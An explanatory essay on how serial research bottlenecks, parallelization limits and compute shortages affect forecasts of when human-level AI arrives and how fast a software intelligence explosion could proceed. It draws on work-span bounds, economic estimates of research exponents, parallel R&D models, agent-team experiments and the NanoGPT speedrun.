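# How serial research bottlenecks affect forecasts of when human-level AI arrives and how fast it takes off

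## Timelines, takeoff and the inputs to AI progress

A serial bottleneck in research is a chain of steps that extra workers cannot shorten, because each step needs the result of the one before. The share of artificial intelligence (AI) research that consists of such chains affects forecasts of when AI will reach the level of skilled people and how fast it will improve afterwards.

Human-level AI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing, though definitions vary. A system that could do everything except AI research would change the economy, but people would still have to develop its successor.

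A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, expressed as probabilities over a range of dates. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070, leaving 20% for later or never. The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2040. Two forecasters can have the same median but disagree widely about the next five years.

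In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave an early timeline of this kind. He thought it more probable than not that people would build a machine far beyond human intelligence within the twentieth century, which puts one point on the curve at more than 50% by the end of 2000. No such machine appeared, and SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that logs such predictions, lists this one as incorrect. But someone who gives a 55% chance expects to be wrong 45 times in 100, so one miss is only mild evidence against the forecaster.

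Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive vary widely, partly because small disagreements about growth rates lead to large disagreements about dates. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times more of some input than developers have today. If the input grows tenfold a year, that takes six years; at fivefold it takes about eight and a half, and at threefold more than twelve. The actual increase needed is also unknown. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), warns that under exponential growth the margins of error widen so fast that a median may be of little use for decisions.

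Takeoff is the period after human-level AI arrives, and takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows during that period. Some forecasters expect a transformation within months, while others expect a shift over decades. Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, so a person can consistently expect human-level AI in 2030 with a slow takeoff, or in 2060 with a takeoff of a few months. But the same inputs drive AI progress before and after human-level AI arrives, so a reason to change one forecast is often a reason to change the other.

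### Compute and software

Compute is the amount of computation available or used, counted in operations such as additions and multiplications. Developers get more of it by spending more or by buying chips that do more operations per dollar. More compute can improve a system even when little else changes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, but it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

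Software covers everything except the hardware: the model's structure, its training algorithm, the methods for choosing data, and the programs around a finished model that let it use tools or work through a long task. Better software can do an existing task with less compute, or do one that no earlier system could.

Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast each source of growth has been increasing. The last two columns below are calculated from their yearly rates.

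| Source of growth | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Share of total growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | about 58× | 17% |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5× | about 9,500× | 38% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× | about 59,000× | 45% |
| All three together | about 11× | about 32 billion× | 100% |

Multiplying the three rates gives the growth of "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were more chips. Genewein and colleagues round it down to tenfold a year. The three rates are not equally reliable to extrapolate. Compute per dollar has kept its pace for six decades, while the other two rates rest on about one decade of data, and spending cannot outgrow the economy for long.

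The software figure comes from comparing how much compute it took to reach the same test score at different times. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a halving every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch estimated a halving every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. Forethought, which collects these results, settles on about six months, partly because the eight-month figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

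Such numbers call for caution because they describe fast progress in one field, AI software, during one period. In a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which Forethought also cites, close to half of the families had almost no gain in efficiency on large problems over several decades. The numbers also miss new abilities. Training on human ratings turned programs that continue a text into assistants that answer questions, and a measure of the compute needed to reach an old test score captures little of that change.

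### Research labour and experiments

Software improves through research, which uses both labour and compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the labour into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the machines and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

In a typical experiment, a researcher trains one model with a change and another without it, then compares the two. AI progress therefore requires compute both for the large training run that produces the finished model and for the many smaller runs that researchers use to decide what goes into it. A laboratory with brilliant researchers but few chips would have more ideas than it could quickly test.

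Anthropic describes most progress as incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up. A laboratory can try twenty fixes at once, but it can't fix what breaks in the next, larger system until it has built and run that system. Forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff speed depend heavily on how much of AI research consists of waits like this, which is an empirical question.

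### Training a model and running copies of it

Computers train a model by passing an enormous quantity of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The main training run takes weeks or months. Running the model means using the finished parameters to produce answers. The parameters are stored as a file, so a developer can copy them at almost no cost and run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows.

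The chips used to train a model can run a great many copies of it at once. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and running takes two. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, its chips process about 1.7 million tokens a second. Running the finished model takes a third as many operations per token, so the same chips could process 5.2 million tokens a second. If each copy produces ten words a second, or about 13 tokens, that is enough for some 400,000 copies. The number of parameters doesn't affect the result. Forethought likewise estimates that a leading model of early 2025 could probably run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and expects many millions within a few years.

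The first AI systems to match human researchers may need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies of such a system would then do the work of a few thousand people, at least until better software reduced the time they needed.

Forethought's count also assumes that developers use efficiency gains to run more copies rather than to run each copy faster. This matters for serial research because adding copies that think at an ordinary pace is like adding workers, which does not relieve a serial bottleneck. Faster copies could shorten the thinking within each step, but not the wait for an experiment to finish.

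### AI that does AI research

Once AI systems can do research, some of the copies can work on AI itself. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". Anyone who accepts the definition should accept that the machine could improve on human designs, but the argument doesn't establish how quickly. Each redesign might take years, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. In that case, the machines would keep getting better, but too slowly to count as an explosion.

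More recent work starts the loop at a lower level of capability, with systems that only match human researchers. AI research is fully automated once AI systems can do every task in it without people. Human-level AI would be able to do this by definition, but full automation could come somewhat earlier, since AI research is only one kind of intellectual work.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while hardware stays fixed. Holding hardware fixed excludes chip design and factory construction, which are slow, and leaves the part of the feedback loop that could run fastest. Forethought uses a toy model to show when progress would accelerate. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Whether progress accelerates depends on how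 many papers the next doubling takes.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, progress slows because the work grows faster than the workforce. If the number rises by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The durations then add up to eight months, when efficiency in the model becomes infinite. No physical process does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape far sooner. The threshold between the two cases is a requirement that exactly doubles each time.

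Forethought assesses whether real software progress would speed up or slow down using a quantity *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Epoch's central estimate of *r* for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate is 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization. Most of the central estimates Forethought lists are above 1, but the range for image recognition includes values below 1. The image recognition estimate also concerns the efficiency of training models, while the toy model concerns the efficiency of running them.

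The toy model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. Suppose doubling their number raised output by only 40%. In the gentler case in the table, the papers needed would still rise by 50% each time, so each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last. A modest loss from working in parallel is therefore enough to make progress in that case slow down instead of accelerating.

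By late 2026, AI wrote most of the leading laboratories' code and did a growing share of their research. At Anthropic, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September, estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude did not operate entirely on its own in any of the kinds of work that Anthropic measured, so AI research was not yet fully automated.

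If AI research is mostly serial, extra money and staff cannot speed it up much, which is a reason to expect human-level AI late. But chips would keep improving in the meantime. If compute per dollar keeps growing by 50% a year, a ten-year delay buys 58 times as much compute for the same money, and a twenty-year delay about 3,300 times as much. The computers available when human-level AI first arrived could then run far more copies of it than if it had arrived earlier. According to a 2010 argument, someone who expects AI late for this reason may therefore have to expect a faster takeoff. Yet if many human researchers could not speed up the work before human-level AI, it is not obvious why many AI researchers could speed it up afterwards.

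## What makes research serial

A research project can contain many chains of tasks in which each task depends on the one before it. The chain that takes longest is the project's critical path, and the project cannot be finished before that chain is. A project has a serial bottleneck when its critical path, rather than the total amount of work, determines how long it takes.

Computer scientists use the same idea to work out how much faster a program can run on many processors, as Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, explains. Applied to research, let W be the total work in researcher-years, D the length of the longest chain in years, and p the number of researchers. If each task occupies one researcher, the best achievable duration T lies between two bounds:

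max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ W/p + D

The lower bound holds because p researchers can do at most p researcher-years of work in a year, and because the project can't finish faster than its longest chain of tasks. The upper bound holds if no researcher sits idle while a task is ready to start. Stony Brook University's *CSE613 lecture 5* proves this by separating the time when everyone is busy from the time when someone is idle, a proof that goes back to work by Graham in 1968 and Brent in 1974. Everyone can be busy for a total of at most W/p years, since by then all the work is done. When someone is idle, every ready task is already under way, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, which can go on for at most D years.

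Suppose a project needs 10,000 researcher-years of work and its longest chain takes 8 years.

| Researchers | Work per researcher (W/p) | Lower bound on duration | Upper bound on duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 years | 100 years | 108 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 10 years | 18 years |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 8 years | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 0.1 years | 8 years | 8.1 years |

Increasing the number of researchers from 100 to 1,000 saves at least 82 years, while increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 saves at most one year. No number of researchers can finish the project more than W/D = 1,250 times as fast as one person would.

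A programmer can find the chains in a program by reading it, but researchers discover theirs as they go, which makes D hard to estimate even in hindsight. If a field made ten discoveries in ten years, each may have depended on the one before, or a small group may have made ten independent discoveries one at a time. Dead ends can also make a search look serial when it didn't have to be. If a team tries 20 methods one after another and only the last works, 20 teams could have tried them all at once and finished sooner.

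That trade has limits. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers running every possible AI experiment at once and keeping the best result. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers work in sequence because they use each result to decide which of the remaining options to ignore.

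Some chains may be impossible to break with any practical number of processors. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but the blanks in a hard puzzle depend on each other, so solving it takes a long chain of reasoning. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues argue that answering mathematical questions and predicting the motion of many interacting bodies are serial in the same way. Their argument assumes that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no efficient parallel ones, which most specialists believe. It also covers only the general case of each problem, and they accept that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough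 approximation. AI researchers usually want a better design, not the best possible one, so approximations may often be enough.

### Where the time goes

Dependence between discoveries creates the chain, but its length in years depends on what happens at each link.

Some of the serial time in research is spent thinking. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites a rule of thumb from neuroscience that neurons fire about 100 times a second, so a one-second mental process can contain only about 100 steps in a row, even with billions of neurons working in parallel. A computer processor in 2013 could run about 100 trillion steps in a row in a day, or more than a billion a second. Each processor step does very little, so the ratio doesn't determine how fast an AI system would think, but it suggests that machines could greatly shorten the thinking part of a chain of research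 steps.

Experiments also take time. Trammell points out that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each run shorter. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a company whose researchers work 50 times as fast as people. A tenth of a year would feel to them like five years, but to fit a five-year training run on 50,000 chips into that time, they would have to spread the computation over 2.5 million chips. This works only if the computation can be divided that far.

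Cheaper chips don't remove this limit either. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that processors' serial speed had hardly risen since 2004. Chip makers had mostly added parallel operations. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider training runs, which can last three months or more, the most important slow process in AI research. They found no direct evidence on how much such processes would hold back progress. Developers might avoid long runs by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one.

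Coordination adds time between serial steps. Someone has to write up a result, others have to read it, and a group has to agree on what to do next. A larger team has more to read and more people to persuade. AI researchers could do much of this faster. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Some human delays might disappear. Yudkowsky discusses the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths are accepted when their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. If Planck was right, science has to wait for people to retire, and hiring more scientists doesn't shorten the wait. This delay comes from human stubbornness and ageing, which AI researchers need not share.

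Physical construction is often the slowest part. Chan and colleagues note that better AI hardware typically requires manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once. A better tool can therefore shorten the critical path even when more staff cannot, though someone has to develop the tool first.

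The mix of causes matters as much as the total, because faster minds shorten only the time spent thinking. If 6 of the 8 years in the earlier example are thinking and 2 are waiting for experiments and equipment, ten times as many minds at ordinary speed would leave D at 8 years. Minds ten times as fast would cut the thinking to 0.6 years and D to 2.6 years, so work along the chain would go about three times as fast. Even minds a thousand times as fast would need slightly more than 2 years. If 2 years were thinking and 6 were waiting, minds ten times as fast would only cut D to 6.2 years.

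Faster thinking can also change which chain is longest. Suppose the same project has another chain with 1 year of thinking and 4 years of waiting. At first, this chain takes 5 years, which is shorter than the longest chain, so it doesn't affect how long the project takes. Once minds are ten times as fast, it takes 4.1 years and becomes the critical path.

### Serial causal depth

Yudkowsky calls the length of such a chain "serial causal depth". In his account, time is useful as an economic resource because it lets events happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity. He argues that the eleventh century differs from the twenty-first mainly by a long series of such discoveries, which people could not easily have made in parallel.

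Part of Yudkowsky's evidence that present-day research is serial is that the chip maker Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so doubling that spending would have been difficult but possible. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its largest future gains to come from discoveries that could only be made after the current ones. If all the valuable discoveries had been one step away, twice as many researchers could have made them in half the time, and Intel would have been planning to cut its research budget afterwards.

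Other explanations fit Intel's behaviour too. A doubled staff might have duplicated some work. Releasing new chips twice as often would have given each factory half as long to earn back its cost. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel might be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. In that case the chain runs through other companies and universities, and we can learn little from Intel's staffing about whether they could go faster. The problems were also getting harder. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement of chips, took many more researchers over time. Intel's choice suggests that doubling its staff was not worth the money, but more staff might still have sped up the work.

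Yudkowsky also notes that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep. If instruments set the pace, he argues, laboratories would run them around the clock, as particle physicists and astronomers do. He concludes that in most fields the limit is the chain of thought in researchers' heads. Closing at night shows that the instruments have spare capacity, but the experiments may still be slow. A cell culture that needs three weeks keeps growing overnight, and the biologist waiting for it may have finished thinking on the first day. By the same test, AI research looks more like astronomy, since a three-month training run continues through every night.

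The contrast between particle physics and mathematics is more convincing. Particle physicists depend on accelerators that are expensive and slow to build, and Yudkowsky sees no obvious way for faster-thinking physicists to speed up the field. Similarly, he imagines that astronomers who thought twice as fast would only be more frustrated by the limits on telescope time. In mathematics, where computers seldom helped in 2013, the only limit was how fast people could think. So the same gain in thinking speed could transform mathematics but barely affect particle physics. AI research lies somewhere between them because its experiments are computations, which need no new accelerator but still take time to run.

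Still, a second telescope would double the observing time, so a fully booked telescope is not in itself a serial bottleneck. Only the years it takes to build another are serial. Mathematics has serial steps too, because a proof may need a theorem that nobody has proved yet. Yudkowsky asks whether mathematics advanced much faster than other fields or at about the same pace, and leaves the question open. If it only kept pace, waiting for instruments cannot be the main reason research in general is slow.

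Research instruments may be slow partly because people think slowly. Yudkowsky argues that as long as human thought sets the pace, nobody gains much from faster equipment, and that once thought speeds up, investment will move to whatever is then slowest. He grants that building equipment would still take longer than rewriting a program. But fast minds could also get more out of existing data. He expects very fast AI systems to spend some time waiting on the physical world, though perhaps not long by human standards. The length of the wait depends on how much a mind can work out without new experiments. He gives possible examples of this, such as predicting the structure of proteins, but no general estimate.

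### Duplicated work, harder ideas and scarce compute

Extra researchers may achieve little even when the work involves no long chain of sequential steps, because some of them repeat each other's work. Economists often describe this loss with the parallelization exponent, λ (lambda). If the number of simultaneous researchers rises by some factor, the pace of research rises by that factor to the power λ. With λ at 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. With λ at 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, and increasing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

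The difficulty exponent, β (beta), measures how much harder new ideas become to find as a technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology's quality halves the annual percentage growth that the same researchers achieve. If β is 0, their growth rate stays the same. λ instead compares a small group of researchers with a large one at the same moment.

A compute bottleneck is a shortage of machines for experiments. Suppose a laboratory needs the results of 1,000 separate experiments, each of which occupies one cluster of chips for a month. The experiments take 100 months with ten clusters, even if the laboratory hires more researchers, and one month with 1,000 clusters. If the experiments can't be divided any further, more clusters can't shorten that month. The compute bottleneck therefore accounts for 99 of the original 100 months, and the remaining month is serial.

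The historical record rarely separates these causes. Yudkowsky judges that science advanced about as much between 1930 and 1970 as between 1970 and 2010, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. Either harder problems or long chains of discoveries would explain this. In his view, both explanations would mean that AI systems expanding onto more hardware could not scale much better than human scientists do. But he finds it most plausible that human institutions waste much of the added effort, a problem that AI researchers might avoid. His argument rests on his impression of progress in many fields, most of which he says he knows only from a distance.

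Writers sometimes confuse λ with serial depth. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) explain λ with the proverb that nine women can't make a baby in a month. Yudkowsky uses the same proverb for serial depth. It fits serial depth better, because if pregnancy followed a power law, adding women would shorten it. With λ at 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden assume for AI research, nine women would need about 2.4 months and 39 would need one.

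A power law reduces the gain from adding researchers, but as long as λ is above zero, enough researchers can reach any pace. Suppose 1,000 researchers would take 10 years to finish a project, with λ at 0.5 and no critical path. Then 100,000 would take one year, and 10 million about five weeks. If the project included 8 years of steps that had to be done in sequence, 10 million researchers would still need 8 years. Chan and colleagues use a power law in their model of AI progress, but they acknowledge that it stops holding at the extreme, partly because some problems have to be solved in sequence. Trammell instead caps how much research effort can be useful at one time.

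Over a limited range, a critical path can look like a power law. If the project with 10,000 researcher-years of work and an 8-year chain always takes the full W/p + D years, doubling the staff from 100 to 200 cuts the duration from 108 years to 58, which matches a λ of about 0.9. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts it from 18 years to 13, for a λ of about 0.5. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 saves only half a year, and λ appears to be less than 0.1. Someone who measured λ on the smallest teams and assumed it was constant would expect 20,000 researchers to finish in about 11 months, when they would actually take eight and a half years.

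## Evidence on how far research can be divided

Extra researchers can try different approaches to the same problem at the same time. The economist Richard Nelson modelled this choice at the RAND Corporation as part of a study of US Air Force research policy. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he found that the case for parallel projects was clearest when the Air Force wants a large advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. Scherer returned to the question in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2007), and in his 2011 revision he works through an example that Nelson published in 1961.

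In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it develops a good one unless all of them are poor. The chance that all n prototypes are poor is 0.6ⁿ, so the expected time is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months.

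| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Saved by the last prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | – |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | 4.3 months |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | 2.6 months |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | 1.6 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. Each prototype after the second saves 60% as many months as the one before it and raises the total cost. If a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million, the best number is three. The project takes at least 40 months with any number of prototypes, because even a good design needs 20 months of prototyping and then 20 of development. Those 40 months are a serial bottleneck, and extra prototypes only reduce the risk of a longer wait.

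Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. With up to three prototypes built this way, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building all three at once therefore costs about $10 million more and saves about 19 months. The case for working in parallel is stronger when the result is more valuable. Working in sequence becomes more attractive when each result helps researchers choose what to try next.

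The two strategies also combine well. Scherer considers projects that each cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success, where a success is worth $25,000 a year. If every project must start in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If the work can run over two years, the best plan allows for 174 projects and gives an 83% chance, though the expected wait rises from 1 year to 1.4. Allowing a second year raises profits substantially, but a third and fourth add little. Scherer assumes that researchers learn nothing from failures, so the calculation probably understates the value of extra rounds.

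AI research fits Nelson's conditions fairly well, since a small experiment costs far less than the main training run. But in his model one success ends the search, while AI developers can often combine improvements. That strengthens the case for parallel work if the improvements don't depend on each other.

### Published values of λ

Economists usually describe the gain from extra researchers with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

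growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort at that moment, and θ is a constant. The exponents are the difficulty exponent and the parallelization exponent from the previous section.

Published values of λ differ widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates from older studies, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) makes new ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4 to forecast how much AI could speed up technological progress in general. Ryan Greenblatt used 0.4, about the harshest penalty he had heard of, when discussing the thought experiment about a company with very fast researchers.

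| Source | λ | Pace with 100 times the effort | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older studies in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 0.10 to 0.85 | 1.6 to 50 times | Statistical fits, several of them to patent data |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess software | 0.39 | 6 times | Progress of one program, 2013–2024 |
| Greenblatt | 0.4 | 6 times | Memory of studies of software engineering |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.6 | 16 times | Assumption for AI research |
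| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 32 times | Assumption from an earlier study |
| Erdil and colleagues, US productivity | 1.33 | 457 times | National data, 1948–2014 |

The value of 3/4 comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others on ideas becoming harder to find, which also assumed it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites other work for a λ above 0.5. It also cites Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers comes from a fall in their average ability, because the most able people become researchers first. Copies of an AI system would not become less able as their number grew, so λ could be closer to 1 for them. But Trammell notes that copies of today's models have very similar biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

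Greenblatt believed that his 0.4 came from studies of software engineering, but he named none, and the figure's source has not been traced. The estimate for chess software is almost the same, but it measures the effect of running more computer tests, not of employing more programmers, so the match may be a coincidence. In Greenblatt's own example, a value of 0.4 would mean that having 50 times as many workers has the same effect as making each worker about five times as fast.

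Some of the low estimates of λ are less reliable because they use patents, which are a poor measure of research. Erdil and colleagues warn that a change in patent law can change the number of patents without any change in the underlying research. If that happens, patent counts will appear to respond weakly to research effort, and the estimate of λ will be too low.

Even an accurate estimate of λ describes only the effect of small changes to today's research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with an alternative equation in which progress depends on the logarithm of effort. Suppose λ is 3/4 today under both equations, and research effort then rises ten-million-fold while ideas get no harder to find. Progress would be about 180,000 times as fast under the usual equation and about 13 times as fast under the logarithmic one. We can't tell from historical data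 which equation is closer to the truth, because no field's research effort has grown that much in a short time.

### Why λ is hard to separate from β

Research effort and technology usually grow together, so disappointing progress could reflect either a low λ or a high β. In the US figures that Erdil and colleagues use, research effort grew by 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity, measured as output for given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41%. For both to grow steadily in Jones's equation, λ × 5.15 must equal β × 1.41. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 satisfies this, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8. Steady growth therefore lets researchers estimate only the ratio λ/β, which is about 0.27 here. That ratio is the *r* that Forethought uses to judge whether software progress would accelerate, so researchers can sometimes estimate *r* well while knowing little about λ.

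Real growth fluctuates, which provides some extra information. But the correlation between effort and productivity in the US data is 0.974, so Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating the two exponents separately. Their best estimate of λ has a standard error of 0.82, so the data fit a λ of 2.7 about as well as they fit a λ of zero, at which extra researchers would achieve nothing.

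The data on Stockfish, a chess program, are better because the number of tests per day was less closely tied to the program's progress. Its developers run these tests on a shared system to evaluate proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, and β at 0.48 with a standard error of 0.07. But people may also run more tests when they expect progress, which would explain some of the apparent effect of testing.

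For several other kinds of software, including computer vision, only an overall growth rate was available. The 90% range for λ in computer vision is 0.29 to 6.0. At the lower end, 100 times the effort would make research about four times as fast, and at the upper end, a trillion times as fast. Forecasters who need a λ for AI research therefore rely mostly on judgement.

### Teams of AI agents

Experimenters can vary the number of AI agents (programs in which a model works through a task by itself) far more easily than the number of human researchers. The experiments so far mostly measure coordination overhead.

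Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, ran 1,902 trials with teams of up to 16 coding agents. In one task, they divided the specification of a short program into four parts and gave each part to a different agent. In teams of eight, the four agents without a part sent 62% of all messages because they had to ask the others for everything. The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of team size, mainly because the agents introduced themselves to each other. It levelled off in the largest teams, where agents began to address everyone at once, so communication need not keep growing with the square of team size.

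In another task, eight agents each owned one step of an eight-step calculation, and the team failed in all ten runs. Every failure arose from disagreement over whether to round the numbers at each step or only at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it, and neither of the two owners involved was clearly responsible for the decision. A single programmer writing the whole calculation would not have needed anyone else's agreement, so dividing work can create new problems as well as duplicate existing ones.

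Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents. Beyond that, doubling the team more than doubled total token use. Eight agents did not necessarily finish fastest, since an agent can use fewer tokens simply because it has less to do. Wu and colleagues also designed a more structured team, with a coordinator and fixed roles, which produced work of competitive quality with a similar number of tokens but took longer.

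Large teams look even worse under a fixed budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with several types of team, all limited to about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. Beyond three or four agents, each agent had too few tokens to reason well. One type of team needed 44 rounds of reasoning on average, about six times as many as a single agent. A laboratory with more chips could give every agent more tokens, so this is a shortage of compute rather than a serial bottleneck.

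None of these results gives a value of λ for AI research. The programming tasks were small, and a team of 16 agents has little to do on a task that one agent can finish quickly. Destefanis and Aste, and Wu and colleagues, also used models weaker than the best of late 2026. The results do show that adding agents without changing how they work together can waste most of the extra effort, but the best team size for building a website is weak evidence about the best size for a large research programme.

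### Tests on the NanoGPT speedrun

NanoGPT is a small open-source program for training a language model about the size of GPT-2. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train such a model to a fixed standard in the least time. Each record is a measured improvement in AI software, so the contest is a convenient small-scale example of AI research.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce improvements that earlier contestants made. A good score shows that an agent can carry out known research, but not how much faster a hundred agents would find something new than one would. In July 2026, Trammell wrote that researchers had still barely studied how far AI research can be done in parallel, a quantity central to his growth model.

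Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a problem such as improving NanoGPT's training efficiency and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. The results would show at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools increase that size.

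Such an experiment could separate λ from β because every group would start from the same program. Ideally, it would measure how long each group takes to reach the same target. In Jones's equation, that time is proportional to 1/I^λ, because every group faces the same difficulty between start and target. If 10 agents took 20 days and 100 agents took 5, then ten times as many agents would have made progress four times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.6. If 1,000 agents also took 5 days, the problem would have reached its parallelization ceiling. Each agent would need the same amount of compute for experiments, since otherwise a shortage of chips might be what held back the larger groups.

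He also suggests examining past speedrun records to see whether contestants could have found the improvements in a different order. Suppose an earlier and a later change each cut training time by 20%, and each works just as well without the other. Two teams could have found them simultaneously. If the later change saves nothing without the earlier one, the contestants probably had to find them in sequence. This test might miss some serial steps, because a change may work well on the original program even though nobody would have thought of it without seeing an earlier result.

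Either test would still measure research on a very small model. A NanoGPT training run takes minutes, while a leading laboratory's main run takes months, so a group of agents could complete a long chain of NanoGPT experiments in a week. λ may therefore be much higher on the speedrun than in research that depends on large runs.

### The mathematics results of late 2026

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, so mathematics is a good place to see how far AI can shorten the time research spends on thinking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the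 model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or advanced about 9% of them.

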